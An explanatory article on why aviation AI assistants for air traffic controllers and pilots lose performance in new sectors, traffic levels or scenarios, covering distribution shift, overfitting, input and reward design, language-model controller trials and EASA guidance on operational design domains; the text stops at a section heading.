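# Testing and achieving consistent performance of aviation AI assistants across operational scenarios

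## What aviation AI assistants do and what proficiency means

An aviation AI assistant is a computer system that advises a pilot or an air traffic controller, or carries out part of their task under their supervision. Research groups in Europe, Britain and the United States have built prototypes that propose ways to keep aircraft apart, handle routine work for a controller, or suggest a diversion airport to a crew with a problem on board. Developers build and test such a system on a limited set of situations, but in service it will face others, such as different airspace, heavier traffic, another aircraft type, or a failure that was not tested.

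Performance can drop sharply when an assistant moves from the conditions it was trained in to new ones. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021), in *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, trained an agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions) to keep simulated airliners apart in one sector, a block of airspace that a controller or small team looks after. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It controlled only speed, and every 12 seconds it could slow each aircraft down, speed it up or leave it alone. The researchers trained it in sector A, the simplest of four, and then ran it without further training in sectors B, C and D, where the routes cross in other patterns. They counted the aircraft that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another, and averaged the count over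 50 simulations.

| Sector | Light traffic | Traffic as in training | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.40 | 24.60 | 22.60 |
| C | 28.00 | 25.69 | 18.80 |
| D | 26.17 | 23.48 | 20.87 |

A perfect score is 30. Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020), in *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, had already tested the same agent design, which averaged 29.99 in sector A and a clean 30 in sector B after training there. The inputs differed a little between the two papers, so the comparison is approximate, but sector B is clearly not too hard for this kind of agent. With training in B it gets every aircraft through. With training only in A it loses five or six out of 30. (Random speed choices in B get about ten through, so the agent did carry over a good deal of what it had learned.)

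The agent performs better in Sector C than in B or D when traffic is light or normal, but it performs worst in C when traffic is heavy. Someone who had tested it only at the training density would have picked C as the safest place to install it.

Newer designs hold up better in unfamiliar airspace, but Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, still name generalisation as a key barrier. Generalisation means maintaining performance in scenarios not used in training or design. They write that a policy (the learned rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions) may work in one airspace structure and fail in another, and that one suited to moderate traffic may become unsafe in heavy traffic or needlessly cautious in light traffic. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference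 between the mix of situations in training and the mix in use.

### Sectors, clearances and separation

*AirTrafficGen* (2025), a paper on generating practice traffic with language models, notes that every sector has its own procedures. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that sectors range in size from a few cubic miles around the busiest airports to more than 30,000 cubic miles at cruising altitude. Within a sector, the controller directs traffic through clearances, which are instructions or permissions to climb to a level, turn onto a heading or change speed. Before an aircraft crosses into the next sector, the controllers of the two sectors agree on a transfer point and a level, a process they call coordination.

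Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft, typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically en route. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will break this minimum within a given look-ahead time if both continue as they are. A loss of separation occurs when they actually break it. A near mid-air collision is far more serious, and Aziz and Wei set its threshold at 500 feet, about one-sixtieth of the 5-nautical-mile minimum. Usage varies between papers. Guo and colleagues use "conflict" for an actual approach within 3 nautical miles, which most other researchers would report as a loss of separation.

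*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that NATS, the UK's main air navigation service provider, teaches trainees to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart even if the controller never gives another instruction. Suppose a pilot asks to climb while another aircraft is crossing above. A controller who clears the first aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the second has ensured separation without needing to act again. A controller who clears it straight through the second aircraft's level, expecting the two tracks to miss, is relying on the wind and on how quickly the pilot responds. The aircraft usually stay apart anyway. An instructor would still mark the second clearance as a fault, but a simulator that counts only losses of separation would not register it.

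An airliner's two pilots split the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and the other pilot's actions, and usually works the radio and reads the checklists. Either pilot can take either role, and a cockpit assistant has to work with pilots in both roles.

### Assistants for controllers and assistants for pilots

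Assistants for controllers use roughly the same information as controllers do: the position, height and speed of each aircraft, the flight plans, the layout of the sector and the agreed transfer conditions. Their output ranges from warnings to actual clearances. The EU-funded AISA project, for example, built a monitor that compares the output of other tools with a network of known facts about the traffic and flags inconsistent results, such as a predicted conflict between aircraft that are not converging. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the monitor caught some faulty outputs in simulation that controllers missed. The controllers disliked its spoken messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Aimee, which NATS has tested at Heathrow, uses live video of the airfield and transcribed speech from pilots to alert the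 tower controller to possible conflicts, Scientific American reports.

Other assistants also propose a solution. ASTRA forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and suggests changes of level, speed or lateral route, as Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*. In the European JARVIS project, eight licensed en-route controllers tried an assistant trained on real controllers' decisions to advise on resolving conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*.

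A few systems act on their own. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed DIRC, a digital controller that performs selected tasks independently and divides the work with a human colleague. In simulations, these pairs handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than the sector's current maximum, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. The international controllers' federation, IFATCA, accepts AI only as decision support that "shall not replace the decision of the ATCO" (air traffic controller), according to its policy in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). A system that issues some clearances independently seems hard to reconcile with that wording.

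Most agents in the research literature also act independently, though only in simulators and on smaller tasks. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), the agent must guide one or two aircraft to the right exit point and level, keep them 5 nautical miles apart and issue few instructions, whereas a controller in a busy sector may handle dozens of aircraft at once.

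Assistants for pilots take in weather, aircraft performance, airspace restrictions and operating procedures, and mostly give advice. DLR's IPAS, from the same project as DIRC, recommends alternate routes and diversion airports when time is short. Pilots told the researchers that accurate recommendations were not enough. They also wanted to know why the system had picked an option and what its limits were, so that they could check it against their own experience. JARVIS also has a cockpit assistant, AIR-DA. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots tried it in autumn 2025.

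A scenario is one concrete situation, defined by the airspace or aircraft, the traffic, the weather, any failures and the starting state. Scenarios with the same structure make up a scenario family, such as all engine fires on one aircraft type or all crossings of two aircraft in one sector. Families differ mainly in airspace and traffic for a controller's assistant, and mainly in the aircraft and what has gone wrong with it for a pilot's assistant.

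### How regulators handle the same problem in people

Regulators do not assume that a competent controller can work any sector. In the European Union a controller's licence carries a rating, which names a type of service, such as aerodrome control or area control with surveillance equipment. The rating alone does not let its holder work. For that the controller needs a unit endorsement, which covers "a specific sector, group of sectors and/or working positions", in the words of the rules that follow EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*. (EASA is the EU's aviation safety agency.)

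To earn the endorsement, a controller completes a course for that unit, normally including on-the-job training with live traffic. EASA's *ATCO.D.045 Composition of unit training* requires each unit to have its own training plan, which the authority must approve. The endorsement lasts at most three years. To extend it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed a new assessment. Each unit also sets a limit, of at most 90 days, on how long a controller may go without using the endorsement. If the endorsement expires, the controller takes the course again.

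EASA's guidance is even stricter about what an endorsement must cover. A controller who fails one component of the assessment should stop using the endorsement until they pass a reassessment. Where traffic is seasonal, the assessment should reflect the busier and more complex periods. If an endorsement covers several sectors, the unit should make sure that the controller stays competent in all of them. Controllers in remote towers, who run an airport by camera, should have a separate endorsement for each airport. As an exception, the first instructors in a new sector may skip the on-the-job phase, because nobody can have trained there on live traffic.

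Whether a pilot needs a new qualification depends on the aircraft. The US rule, eCFR's *§ 61.31 Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*, requires a type rating for anyone who commands a large aircraft, a turbojet aeroplane, a powered-lift aircraft (one that takes off vertically and then flies on wings) or any other type that the regulator specifies. Under eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency*, the rating involves a practical test at airline level. For a smaller change, such as moving to an aeroplane with a tailwheel or an engine of more than 200 horsepower, a pilot needs training and a one-time endorsement from an instructor who has found the pilot proficient. Moving between two simple light aircraft of the same class generally requires no new rating. Regulators therefore accept some transfer of proficiency without a new check where they judge the difference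 to be small.

None of this law applies to software, but if an experienced, licensed controller needs a new course and a new assessment for a sector outside the endorsement, an AI assistant's good results in its old sector are a weak reason to use it in a new one. Controllers also have the advantage that they can notice when a situation is beyond their ability. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025), most of which applies from 1 January 2029, controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop and report it. The agent from sector A could not do this, because its only possible outputs in any sector were "slower", "same speed" and "faster".

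In other respects the comparison favours software. Developers can run an assistant through thousands of simulated hours in the new sector before it goes live, which no trainee could manage. A model with fixed weights also doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, which is what the 90-day limit guards against. It would be better to recheck the assistant when the sector's routes change or the model is updated. People might also need less local training than they get now. In *Generic Airspace Concepts and Research*, Mogford at NASA compared five experienced controllers in familiar and unfamiliar sectors, using an information display meant to reduce how much they had to memorise for a new sector.

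### Proficiency

The 2025 EU regulation also contains definitions that apply to machines with little change. An assessment determines whether a person meets a required level of performance under given conditions. Each performance criterion specifies an observable behaviour, one or more conditions, and a standard, which is the acceptable level of performance. For an AI assistant, proficiency likewise means meeting a stated standard on a stated range of scenarios with a stated reliability. For example, a claim of proficiency might be that in each of sectors A to D, and at each traffic level from one aircraft arriving every 10 minutes to one every 2.6 minutes, no two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other in at least 999 runs out of 1,000. These numbers are invented, but someone could test the claim and find it false. The claim "The assistant resolves 96 per cent of conflicts" is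 harder to test because it does not specify which conflicts, where they occurred, or what happened in the other 4 per cent.

Average accuracy is the assistant's probability of meeting the standard in each scenario family, weighted by that family's share of the test set and added up. Proficiency requires that probability to reach the stated reliability in every family, whatever its share. For the agent from sector A, suppose that nine test runs in ten take place in sector A, where the design scored 29.99 aircraft out of 30, and one in ten in sector C with heavy traffic, where it scored 18.80. The average is 28.9 aircraft, or 96 per cent, even though more than a third of the aircraft in sector C fail to get through cleanly. A tester could raise the average further by adding more runs in sector A.

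In the NATS assessment of trainee controllers that Carvell and colleagues adapted for AI agents, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency, so excellent planning cannot make up for unsatisfactory safety. "Proficiency problem" here means the difficulty of achieving, and of showing, the same standard of performance in every scenario the assistant will face. It is not an established term in aviation.

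Reliability matters even when the average is nearly perfect. Brittain and colleagues report a mean of 29.99 in sector A over 200 runs of 30 aircraft each, with a standard deviation of 0.141. These figures fit 199 faultless runs and one in which a pair of aircraft came too close. That is an excellent result for a research prototype, but a sector with 500 flights a day would handle the same 6,000 flights in twelve days. Whether one such event every twelve days is tolerable depends partly on whether a controller reviews each suggestion. A controller who does may well catch the bad one, but has less chance to do so when the system issues the clearance itself.

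## Why an assistant that works in one scenario fails in another

The agent from sector A did worse in sector B, but a tester can't determine why from its score alone. Sector B may contain more of the encounters that the agent already handled badly. The agent may have learned the routes of sector A instead of a general way to keep aircraft apart. Its inputs may mean something different in sector B, or its reward and actions may not suit the traffic there. An assistant that runs on a language model can also fail because it follows common practice where the local procedure differs. Any assistant can fail because its developers trained it on a simplified task that left out something the job requires. Several of these causes can occur together, and more training data fixes only some of them, so a tester needs to identify which ones are present.

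### A changed mix of situations

Distribution shift is the broadest of these causes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to split up the damage it does. Let x be a situation, such as two aircraft crossing at a given angle and speed. P(x) is the share of training situations that are of this kind, and Q(x) is the share in operation. The assistant's error rate in situation x is r_P(x) in the training setting and r_Q(x) in operation. The expected error is the average over all situations, weighted by how often each occurs:

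```
training error  = Σ P(x) · r_P(x)
operating error = Σ Q(x) · r_Q(x)
```

To compare the two, Cai and colleagues add a mix S that contains only situations common to both settings. The change in error then has three parts:

```
operating error − training error
  =  Σ S(x)·r_P(x) − Σ P(x)·r_P(x)   familiar situations, more of them hard
  +  Σ S(x)·r_Q(x) − Σ S(x)·r_P(x)   same situations, different results
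  +  Σ Q(x)·r_Q(x) − Σ S(x)·r_Q(x)   situations rare or absent in training
```

Suppose an assistant moves to a new sector with the following traffic (the numbers are invented).

| Encounter | Share, old sector | Error, old sector | Share, new sector | Error, new sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, both aircraft level | 90% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Crossing, one aircraft climbing | 10% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
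| Head-on | 0% | – | 20% | 30% |

The overall error rises from 1.4 to 9.6 per cent. If S is an even split of level and climbing crossings, matching the familiar traffic in the new sector, the harder mix accounts for 1.6 of the 8.2 added percentage points, worse results on climbing crossings for 1.5, and the head-on encounters for 5.1. A different choice of S would shift some points between the harder mix and the new situations, and Cai and colleagues warn that this boundary can be arbitrary.

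Climbing crossings can go worse in the new sector even if they look the same on the radar, partly because the radar does not show everything that affects an aircraft's path. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of London's en route airspace that draws on real operational data. It lists the aircraft's mass, the airline's procedures, the pilot's intentions and the local weather among the reasons real flights depart from their predicted paths. If the new sector has more heavily loaded long-haul departures, the same aircraft type will climb more slowly there, and a clearance that worked in the old sector may leave too little room.

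The formula comes from work on prediction models, whose outputs do not affect their later inputs. But when an agent slows one aircraft, it changes the encounters that follow, so testers should measure the operating mix in runs where the agent is in control as well as in recordings of human controllers.

A tester can recognise a changed mix of scenarios by comparing error rates for each scenario family before looking at the total. If only the total has worsened, the mix has changed. If the errors cluster in families that rarely appear in the training log, the situations are new. A small family can also get much worse without changing the average much. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups with a large drop in performance, after an expert has set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop worth reporting.

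New situations can arise from speech as well as geometry. An assistant that works from transcribed radio calls, as Aimee does at Heathrow, depends on a speech recogniser. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025) point out that the public collections of controller speech consist mainly of Western accents. They cite a survey in which transcription accuracy differed by up to 26.37 per cent between accents. Local landmark names and phrases also make transcription harder.

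A team from Singapore's air force retrained the speech recogniser Whisper on Southeast Asian recordings and reached a word error rate of 9.82 per cent, or about one word in ten. Versions of Whisper tuned to Western accents had reached 1.19 per cent on a European collection, but that collection comes from simulator sessions, so accent is probably not the only reason for the gap. A tester who reports one error rate for all speakers would miss this difference.

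### Overfitting to one route structure or traffic density

An agent that learns by trial and error keeps any habit that earns reward in its training airspace, even one that works only there. If every conflict in training happens at the same crossing, slowing down near that spot works as well as judging the encounter. Developers call this overfitting, and it can cause trouble even within one control centre. According to Pepper and colleagues, London's area control centre has 32 base sectors, which supervisors combine into between 5 and 15 larger ones as traffic changes, so an agent that has learned one arrangement may face a different one later the same day.

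An agent can also overfit to a simulator that lacks randomness. Pepper and colleagues note that many learning methods implicitly learn such a simulator's exact, noise-free trajectories and then do poorly with real traffic. Testers can check for this by slightly varying the climb rates and pilot delays. If these small changes produce many new failures, the agent was relying on exact timing.

A rule for when to act can be right in one route structure and late in another because aircraft tracks cross at different angles. If two aircraft at the same level are equally far from a crossing point and both fly towards it at v = 480 knots, the gap between them shrinks at 2v sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their tracks. If an agent has learned to act when they are 20 nautical miles apart, the time left before they are within 5 nautical miles is 15 nautical miles divided by that closing speed,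 so wider angles leave less time.

| Angle between tracks | Closing speed | Time left at 20 miles | Gap when 80 seconds are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 248 knots | 217 seconds | 10.5 miles |
| 90° | 679 knots | 80 seconds | 20 miles |
| 180° (head-on) | 960 knots | 56 seconds | 26 miles |

If all the training routes crossed at 90 degrees, "act at 20 miles" and "act 80 seconds before" are the same rule, and the training results cannot show which one the assistant learned. If the pilot's response and the turn together take 70 seconds, the distance rule works at 90 degrees but acts 14 seconds too late when the aircraft meet head-on. At 30 degrees it acts more than two minutes before it has to, so it may give an unnecessary instruction. The time rule gives the same warning at all three angles and would also adjust if the aircraft flew slower. The same warning may still not be enough at every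 angle, since a turn that separates the aircraft quickly at one angle may do so slowly at another.

Overfitting to traffic density is harder to spot because heavy traffic is also more difficult to handle. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to steer one aircraft through a simulated airspace with 12 fixed routes. The aircraft came within 10 kilometres of another at the same level in 0.7 per cent of runs with 24 other aircraft, 8 per cent with 36 and 10.7 per cent with 48. The training airspace held about 36 aircraft, so most of the increase occurred at or below the training density and can't be attributed to traffic heavier than the agent was trained on.

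A fairer check is to train a second copy of the agent in the condition where the first fails. If the copy does well there, the task was feasible and the original had overfitted. The results for sector B suggest overfitting, since the same design got every aircraft through after training there. If the copy also fails, the problem is in the inputs, the actions, the reward or the difficulty of the task.

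### Inputs that lose their meaning elsewhere

The inputs to the agent from sector A included each aircraft's current location and its distance to the intersection. That distance has no clear meaning in airspace without fixed routes. A location just before a crossing in sector A may be on an empty stretch of route in sector B, but the network would probably respond to it in the same way. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, avoided absolute positions for this reason. Their agent received the distance and angle to the other aircraft and to its own goal, along with speeds and headings.

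Much of the early work on reinforcement learning for aircraft separation focused on how to design the inputs. Guo and colleagues date the first use of deep reinforcement learning for en route control on fixed routes to a 2019 paper by Brittain and Wei. A simple neural network has a fixed number of input slots, but the number of aircraft in a sector keeps changing. Aziz and Wei explain that early designs filled the spare slots with padding. Padding did not allow a network with room for ten aircraft to accept an eleventh.

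*A Deep Ensemble Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Air Traffic Control* (2020) gave each agent the relative distance and velocity of only the nearest few aircraft, so the input stayed the same size however busy the sector became. Other groups tried networks that process the aircraft one after another, or that treat the traffic as a graph. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023), the network weights every surrounding aircraft and combines them into a fixed-length summary. The input for each aircraft includes its distance, bearing, heading and altitude relative to the agent's own aircraft.

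This work did not solve the problem of generalisation, although *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) listed generalisation among the strengths of reinforcement learning. Guo and Wei, who co-wrote the survey, had also run the tests in sectors B, C and D. The survey's claim fits those results if it means generalising to new traffic in a familiar setting, which these agents often handle.

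Even a relative input can leave out the aircraft that matters. The agents that Li and colleagues tested received data on only the three nearest aircraft, partly to keep attention on the most imminent threats. But the nearest aircraft are not always the most urgent. If three aircraft were flying parallel to the agent's own, 8 miles away and at the same speed, the agent would have no information about a fourth that was 20 miles away, approaching head-on and 56 seconds from a loss of separation. Light traffic would rarely produce this arrangement, so tests in light traffic would rarely reveal the problem.

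A tester can look for faulty inputs without running a new sector. When the tester shifts or rotates the whole scenario, including its routes, boundaries and wind, the right instruction stays the same relative to the traffic. If the agent's choice changes, it is reacting to coordinates. Listing the aircraft in a different order should not change the choice either. With a padded network, the failure appears at one exact number of aircraft, whereas difficulty normally increases gradually as traffic grows.

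### Rewards and actions made for one setting

Some conflicts can't be resolved with the actions available to the agent. The agent from sector A could only change speed, which can be enough where routes cross, because one aircraft can arrive later than the other. But two airliners flying towards each other on the same route and at the same level will meet at any speed they can fly, unless one turns, climbs or descends. Aziz and Wei give the same limitation as a likely reason their newer agent spent longer in loss of separation where routes crossed freely.

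The same action can also have different effects on different aircraft. *BVR Sim* (2026), a study of simulated air combat, trained an agent only on the F-16 and then had it fly four other fighters. The agent made the tactical decisions, and a lower-level controller turned them into aircraft movements. The agent won 45.5 per cent of its fights on average when the controller had settings for the aircraft being flown, and 13.2 per cent when the controller kept the F-16 settings. The figures are archived totals without repeated training runs, and combat is very different from airline flying. Still, the agent's decision rule was identical in both conditions, so the difference came from how the aircraft carried out its decisions.

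Osipychev and colleagues ran into a civil version of the problem when they moved their agent to a Cessna 208, a single-engine turboprop. Connecting the agent's output directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, so they had the agent plan a route of 20 waypoints for the existing controller to follow.

A reward based on one separation minimum can also lead an agent to break a larger one. Guo and colleagues gave the full penalty when two aircraft came within 3 nautical miles of each other, a smaller penalty between 3 and 10 miles that shrank with distance, and a small deduction for every change of speed. An agent trained with that reward may accept a gap of 4 miles to avoid a speed change. This is legal where the minimum is 3 miles, but it is a loss of separation in an en route sector with a 5-mile minimum.

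The reward's balance between safety and efficiency can also be badly off without anyone noticing in training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, PPO finished training with a slightly higher reward than the team's own method, Diffusion-AC, but with 48 other aircraft, PPO lost separation in 10.7 per cent of runs and Diffusion-AC in 2.8 per cent. In those runs, PPO's reward for reaching the goal averaged about −98 and its safety reward about −2. Safety made up only about 2 per cent of the total, so a large difference in safety barely changed the score.

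When a run fails, the tester can keep the situation the same and have a computer search the permitted actions for a safe sequence, or ask an air traffic controller to resolve the conflict using only those actions. If nothing works, the agent needs more actions to choose from or needs to start acting earlier. If a safe sequence exists but earns less reward than what the agent did, the reward function is wrong.

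### General knowledge in place of local procedure

Language models learn from text about many airports, airlines and aircraft, so the most common answer can be wrong for a unit that has its own procedures. A cockpit assistant can make a similar mistake when it departs from the handbook for the aircraft being flown.

Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller for a real Cessna flight around San Francisco Bay. They fed each model the pilot's 36 transmissions one at a time and compared its replies with those of the real controllers. The flight left Palo Alto and came back through the Hayward and Oakland area, so it passed between several control units. The models reliably reproduced the form of controller speech but fell short on its operational content. For example, a model that had been working from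 its own earlier replies answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service, told the pilot to keep the transponder code, and handed the flight over to Hayward on frequency 120.2.

Some of the prompts already contained local information, including frequencies, so missing facts explain only part of the failures. The researchers wrote five prompts, from a bare statement of the role to a long set of rules based on errors a pilot had found. The least detailed prompts did best, and the most detailed one did much worse as the models' own mistakes accumulated in the conversation. Its performance recovered when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real ones. Adding a complete transcript from another flight also helped. The experiment therefore mixes two faults, weak knowledge of local practice and losing track of a long exchange. Newer models may follow the exchange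 better, but no model's training data will include changes that two units made to their transfer agreement last week.

These errors are easy to miss because the answer is fluent and would be correct somewhere else. A tester can expose them by changing one local fact in the assistant's documents, such as a handover frequency or transfer level, and asking again. If the assistant gives the old answer, it is not using the document. A tester can also ask about an invented sector that has no documents. If the reply is confident and specific, the assistant is filling gaps with general knowledge.

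### A task that leaves out part of the job

Carvell and colleagues blame much of the slow progress in automating control decisions on a mismatch between the research problem and the real one. Researchers simplify the task to suit their method, which then solves a problem that controllers do not face. Osipychev and colleagues' agent avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated runs, and most of the failures began with the aircraft already too close together. But each run had only two aircraft, in two dimensions, with perfect information. The other aircraft never changed course or speed, so the result gives little guidance for cases in which the other pilot also turns.

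The London simulator includes more of what an en route controller has to deal with than separation alone. Pepper and colleagues include eleven kinds of clearance, such as "descend when ready to be level by" a given point, whereas Guo and colleagues had three speed choices. Agents see the forecast wind but not the true wind that moves the aircraft, and the simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand. Each aircraft must also leave the sector under the conditions agreed with the next sector. An agent can do well on separation without accounting for any of these factors.

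Simplification can err on the safe side. Osipychev and colleagues limited their simulated aircraft to turns of 3 degrees per second, although the Cessna could manage 5, so that the real aircraft could fly any route the agent planned. But leaving out a demand, such as a late pilot response, makes the results look better than they should.

Unlike the other causes, an incomplete task does not show up in the test results, because a simulator without wind cannot produce a failure caused by wind. The tester has to compare the job's requirements with what the simulator contains, line by line. Carvell and colleagues did this for their assessment of AI agents and published the list. Their test did not cover radio phraseology or resolving conflicts with neighbouring sectors, and they listed wind as only partly covered because the simulator can switch it off. Human judgement can expose other gaps. In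 that assessment, instructors failed two agents on safety although neither had lost separation.

### What more data can cure

More varied training works best against overfitting. *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization* (2024) tested this in road driving. An agent trained at one traffic density succeeded in 98.9 per cent of runs at that density. Its success rate fell to 93.9 per cent when vehicles arrived at a rate roughly 30 per cent higher, and to 66.5 per cent when the rate was roughly 40 per cent higher. An agent trained with randomised traffic stayed at 99.8 per cent or above throughout and drove only 3 to 4 per cent slower. Air traffic has a third dimension and much longer delays between instruction and effect, so the size of the benefit may differ in aviation.

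Data also helps with a changed mix and with new situations. If the new sector only has more of the hard encounters already in the training data, developers can give those more weight. For head-on encounters or accents that the training set lacks, Cai and colleagues advise collecting new examples and retraining on them. But retraining can make a model lose some of its earlier abilities. When the same situation leads to different results, the old data may be useless. Developers then need fresh data from the new site or an additional input that accounts for the difference. For the heavily loaded aircraft, that input could be the climb rate measured so far.

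An agent that can only change speed will not learn to turn, however many head-on encounters it trains on. An agent that sees only three aircraft cannot learn to avoid a fourth, and more training under a reward that gives safety little weight will mostly improve efficiency. Fixing these faults requires changing the design and then retraining the agent. If the simulator leaves out one of the task's demands, extra runs can help only after that demand is added. Training is not enough for local procedures, because a model trained on last year's version can still give the wrong frequency today. The assistant needs the current document, and someone has to check that the assistant follows it.

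## Defining the conditions the assistant must handle

A tester can't call a situation new until someone has written down which situations the assistant is meant to handle. Developers of an assistant for a real control centre need this document early, because both the training data and the tests depend on it. The researchers who trained the agent in sector A didn't need one, because their simulator fixed the routes and the traffic.

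### From the job to the learned component

EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives the most detailed guidance on defining these conditions. In Issue 02, from March 2024, EASA asks developers to start with the job and work down to the learned component.

| Description | What it contains | Who works from it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The users, their tasks, the split of work between person and system, typical situations told step by step, known risks | Controllers or pilots, managers, safety assessors |
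| Operational domain (OD) | The conditions under which the whole system must work, such as airspace, weather and traffic | System engineers, safety assessors, the regulator |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for the learned component, as parameters with ranges | Data engineers, model developers, testers |

For an assistant that resolves conflicts, the concept of operations might state that the assistant proposes up to three solutions, and the controller picks one and gives the instruction by radio. It should also cover problems such as a radar failure, because EASA wants it to include situations where the system does not perform as expected. The OD gives the altitudes, weather and traffic in which all this has to work.

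The ODD adds conditions that matter only to the model. EASA mentions image blur from a vibrating camera and microphone sensitivity. For a conflict assistant, the age of the radar positions it receives would be one such condition.

The ODD is often narrower than the OD. An assistant whose model was trained only on normal traffic may still have to stay in use while an aircraft with an emergency crosses the sector. A simpler rule-based tool or the controller, for example, must then handle the conditions outside the ODD. Developers occasionally give a parameter a wider range in the ODD than in the OD, because training slightly beyond the limit can improve performance.

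EASA does not prescribe a format for any of this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, 2026) proposes one with five steps. Developers write the concept of operations, define the OD, break the system into functions to identify which use machine learning, define the ODD for those functions, and then choose the model's inputs.

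Both domains are tables. Each row names a condition, gives its values and marks it as included or excluded. The rows fall into three groups: fixed features (such as airspace structure), the environment, and moving objects (such as other aircraft). The ODD table adds a fourth group for conditions that other parts of the system introduce, and two columns for how often the values occur and which sensor supplies them.

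In the DLR format, marking a row as included means that the system works under that condition in every combination with the other included conditions. The format treats any unlisted condition as having no effect, so the developers have to check that this is true of the conditions they leave out.

Werner and colleagues tried the framework on PYCASX, an open-source collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of advice to pilots. It produced a more detailed operational design domain than others had written for the same use. More detail gives testers more to check, but it isn't evidence that the resulting model is safer.

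*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) reproduces an ODD with only six parameters for a related system: the time to loss of separation, the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. These parameters can describe an encounter between two aircraft anywhere, but they leave out the weather and any third aircraft.

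The term ODD has a different meaning in work on self-driving cars. Werner and colleagues point out that the car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system, which EASA calls the OD.

### Scenarios or parameters

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two ways of describing an operational design domain. Developers of self-driving cars use scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. For aviation, the paper proposes parameters with ranges and names for the kinds of data that can occur.

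One example is a model used during take-off. Its domain covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ranges | Mach 0.3 at 5,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.4 at 5,000 feet |
| Corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
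| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 feet |
| Inlier | Wrong data that looks valid | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the written ranges, but only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

Some corner cases cannot occur, so they do not need to be tested. Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, for example, would require a runway at that altitude, and the paper treats this corner as infeasible.

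The example also contains two mistakes in the domain itself. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the upper limit should have been about 0.5. This mistake is fairly easy to find because the cargo flights show up as outliers. The second mistake, a missing temperature parameter, is much harder to find. On a warm day the model receives a speed and altitude that both look normal and gives an answer suited to other conditions. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in service may not detect such cases, since anyone who knew to measure temperature would already have put it in the domain.

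With parameters, a developer can check by computer which conditions the data covers. For example, they can count the recorded encounters with tracks crossing at more than 130 degrees and find that there are none. A list of scenarios does not allow this check, because nobody can tell how much of the range of conditions between two scenarios is missing from the data.

Scenarios capture order and cause better than tables do. Suppose a pilot misses a call, the controller repeats it, and the aircraft starts its climb 40 seconds late, just as another begins to descend. A table can record the 40 seconds, but not why the delay happened or what the controller was doing during it. Controllers can also read a scenario and object that nobody works that way, which they are less likely to do with a row of numbers.

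The two approaches overlap in practice. Werner and colleagues took their table format from ISO 34503, a standard for road vehicles, and EASA asks for step-by-step situations in the concept of operations as well as parameters in the ODD. Developers can use each approach to find gaps in the other. For example, the missed call scenario shows that the table should include response time, and if the table lists crossing angles up to 180 degrees, developers can see that they still need to write a head-on scenario.

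### What EASA asks for

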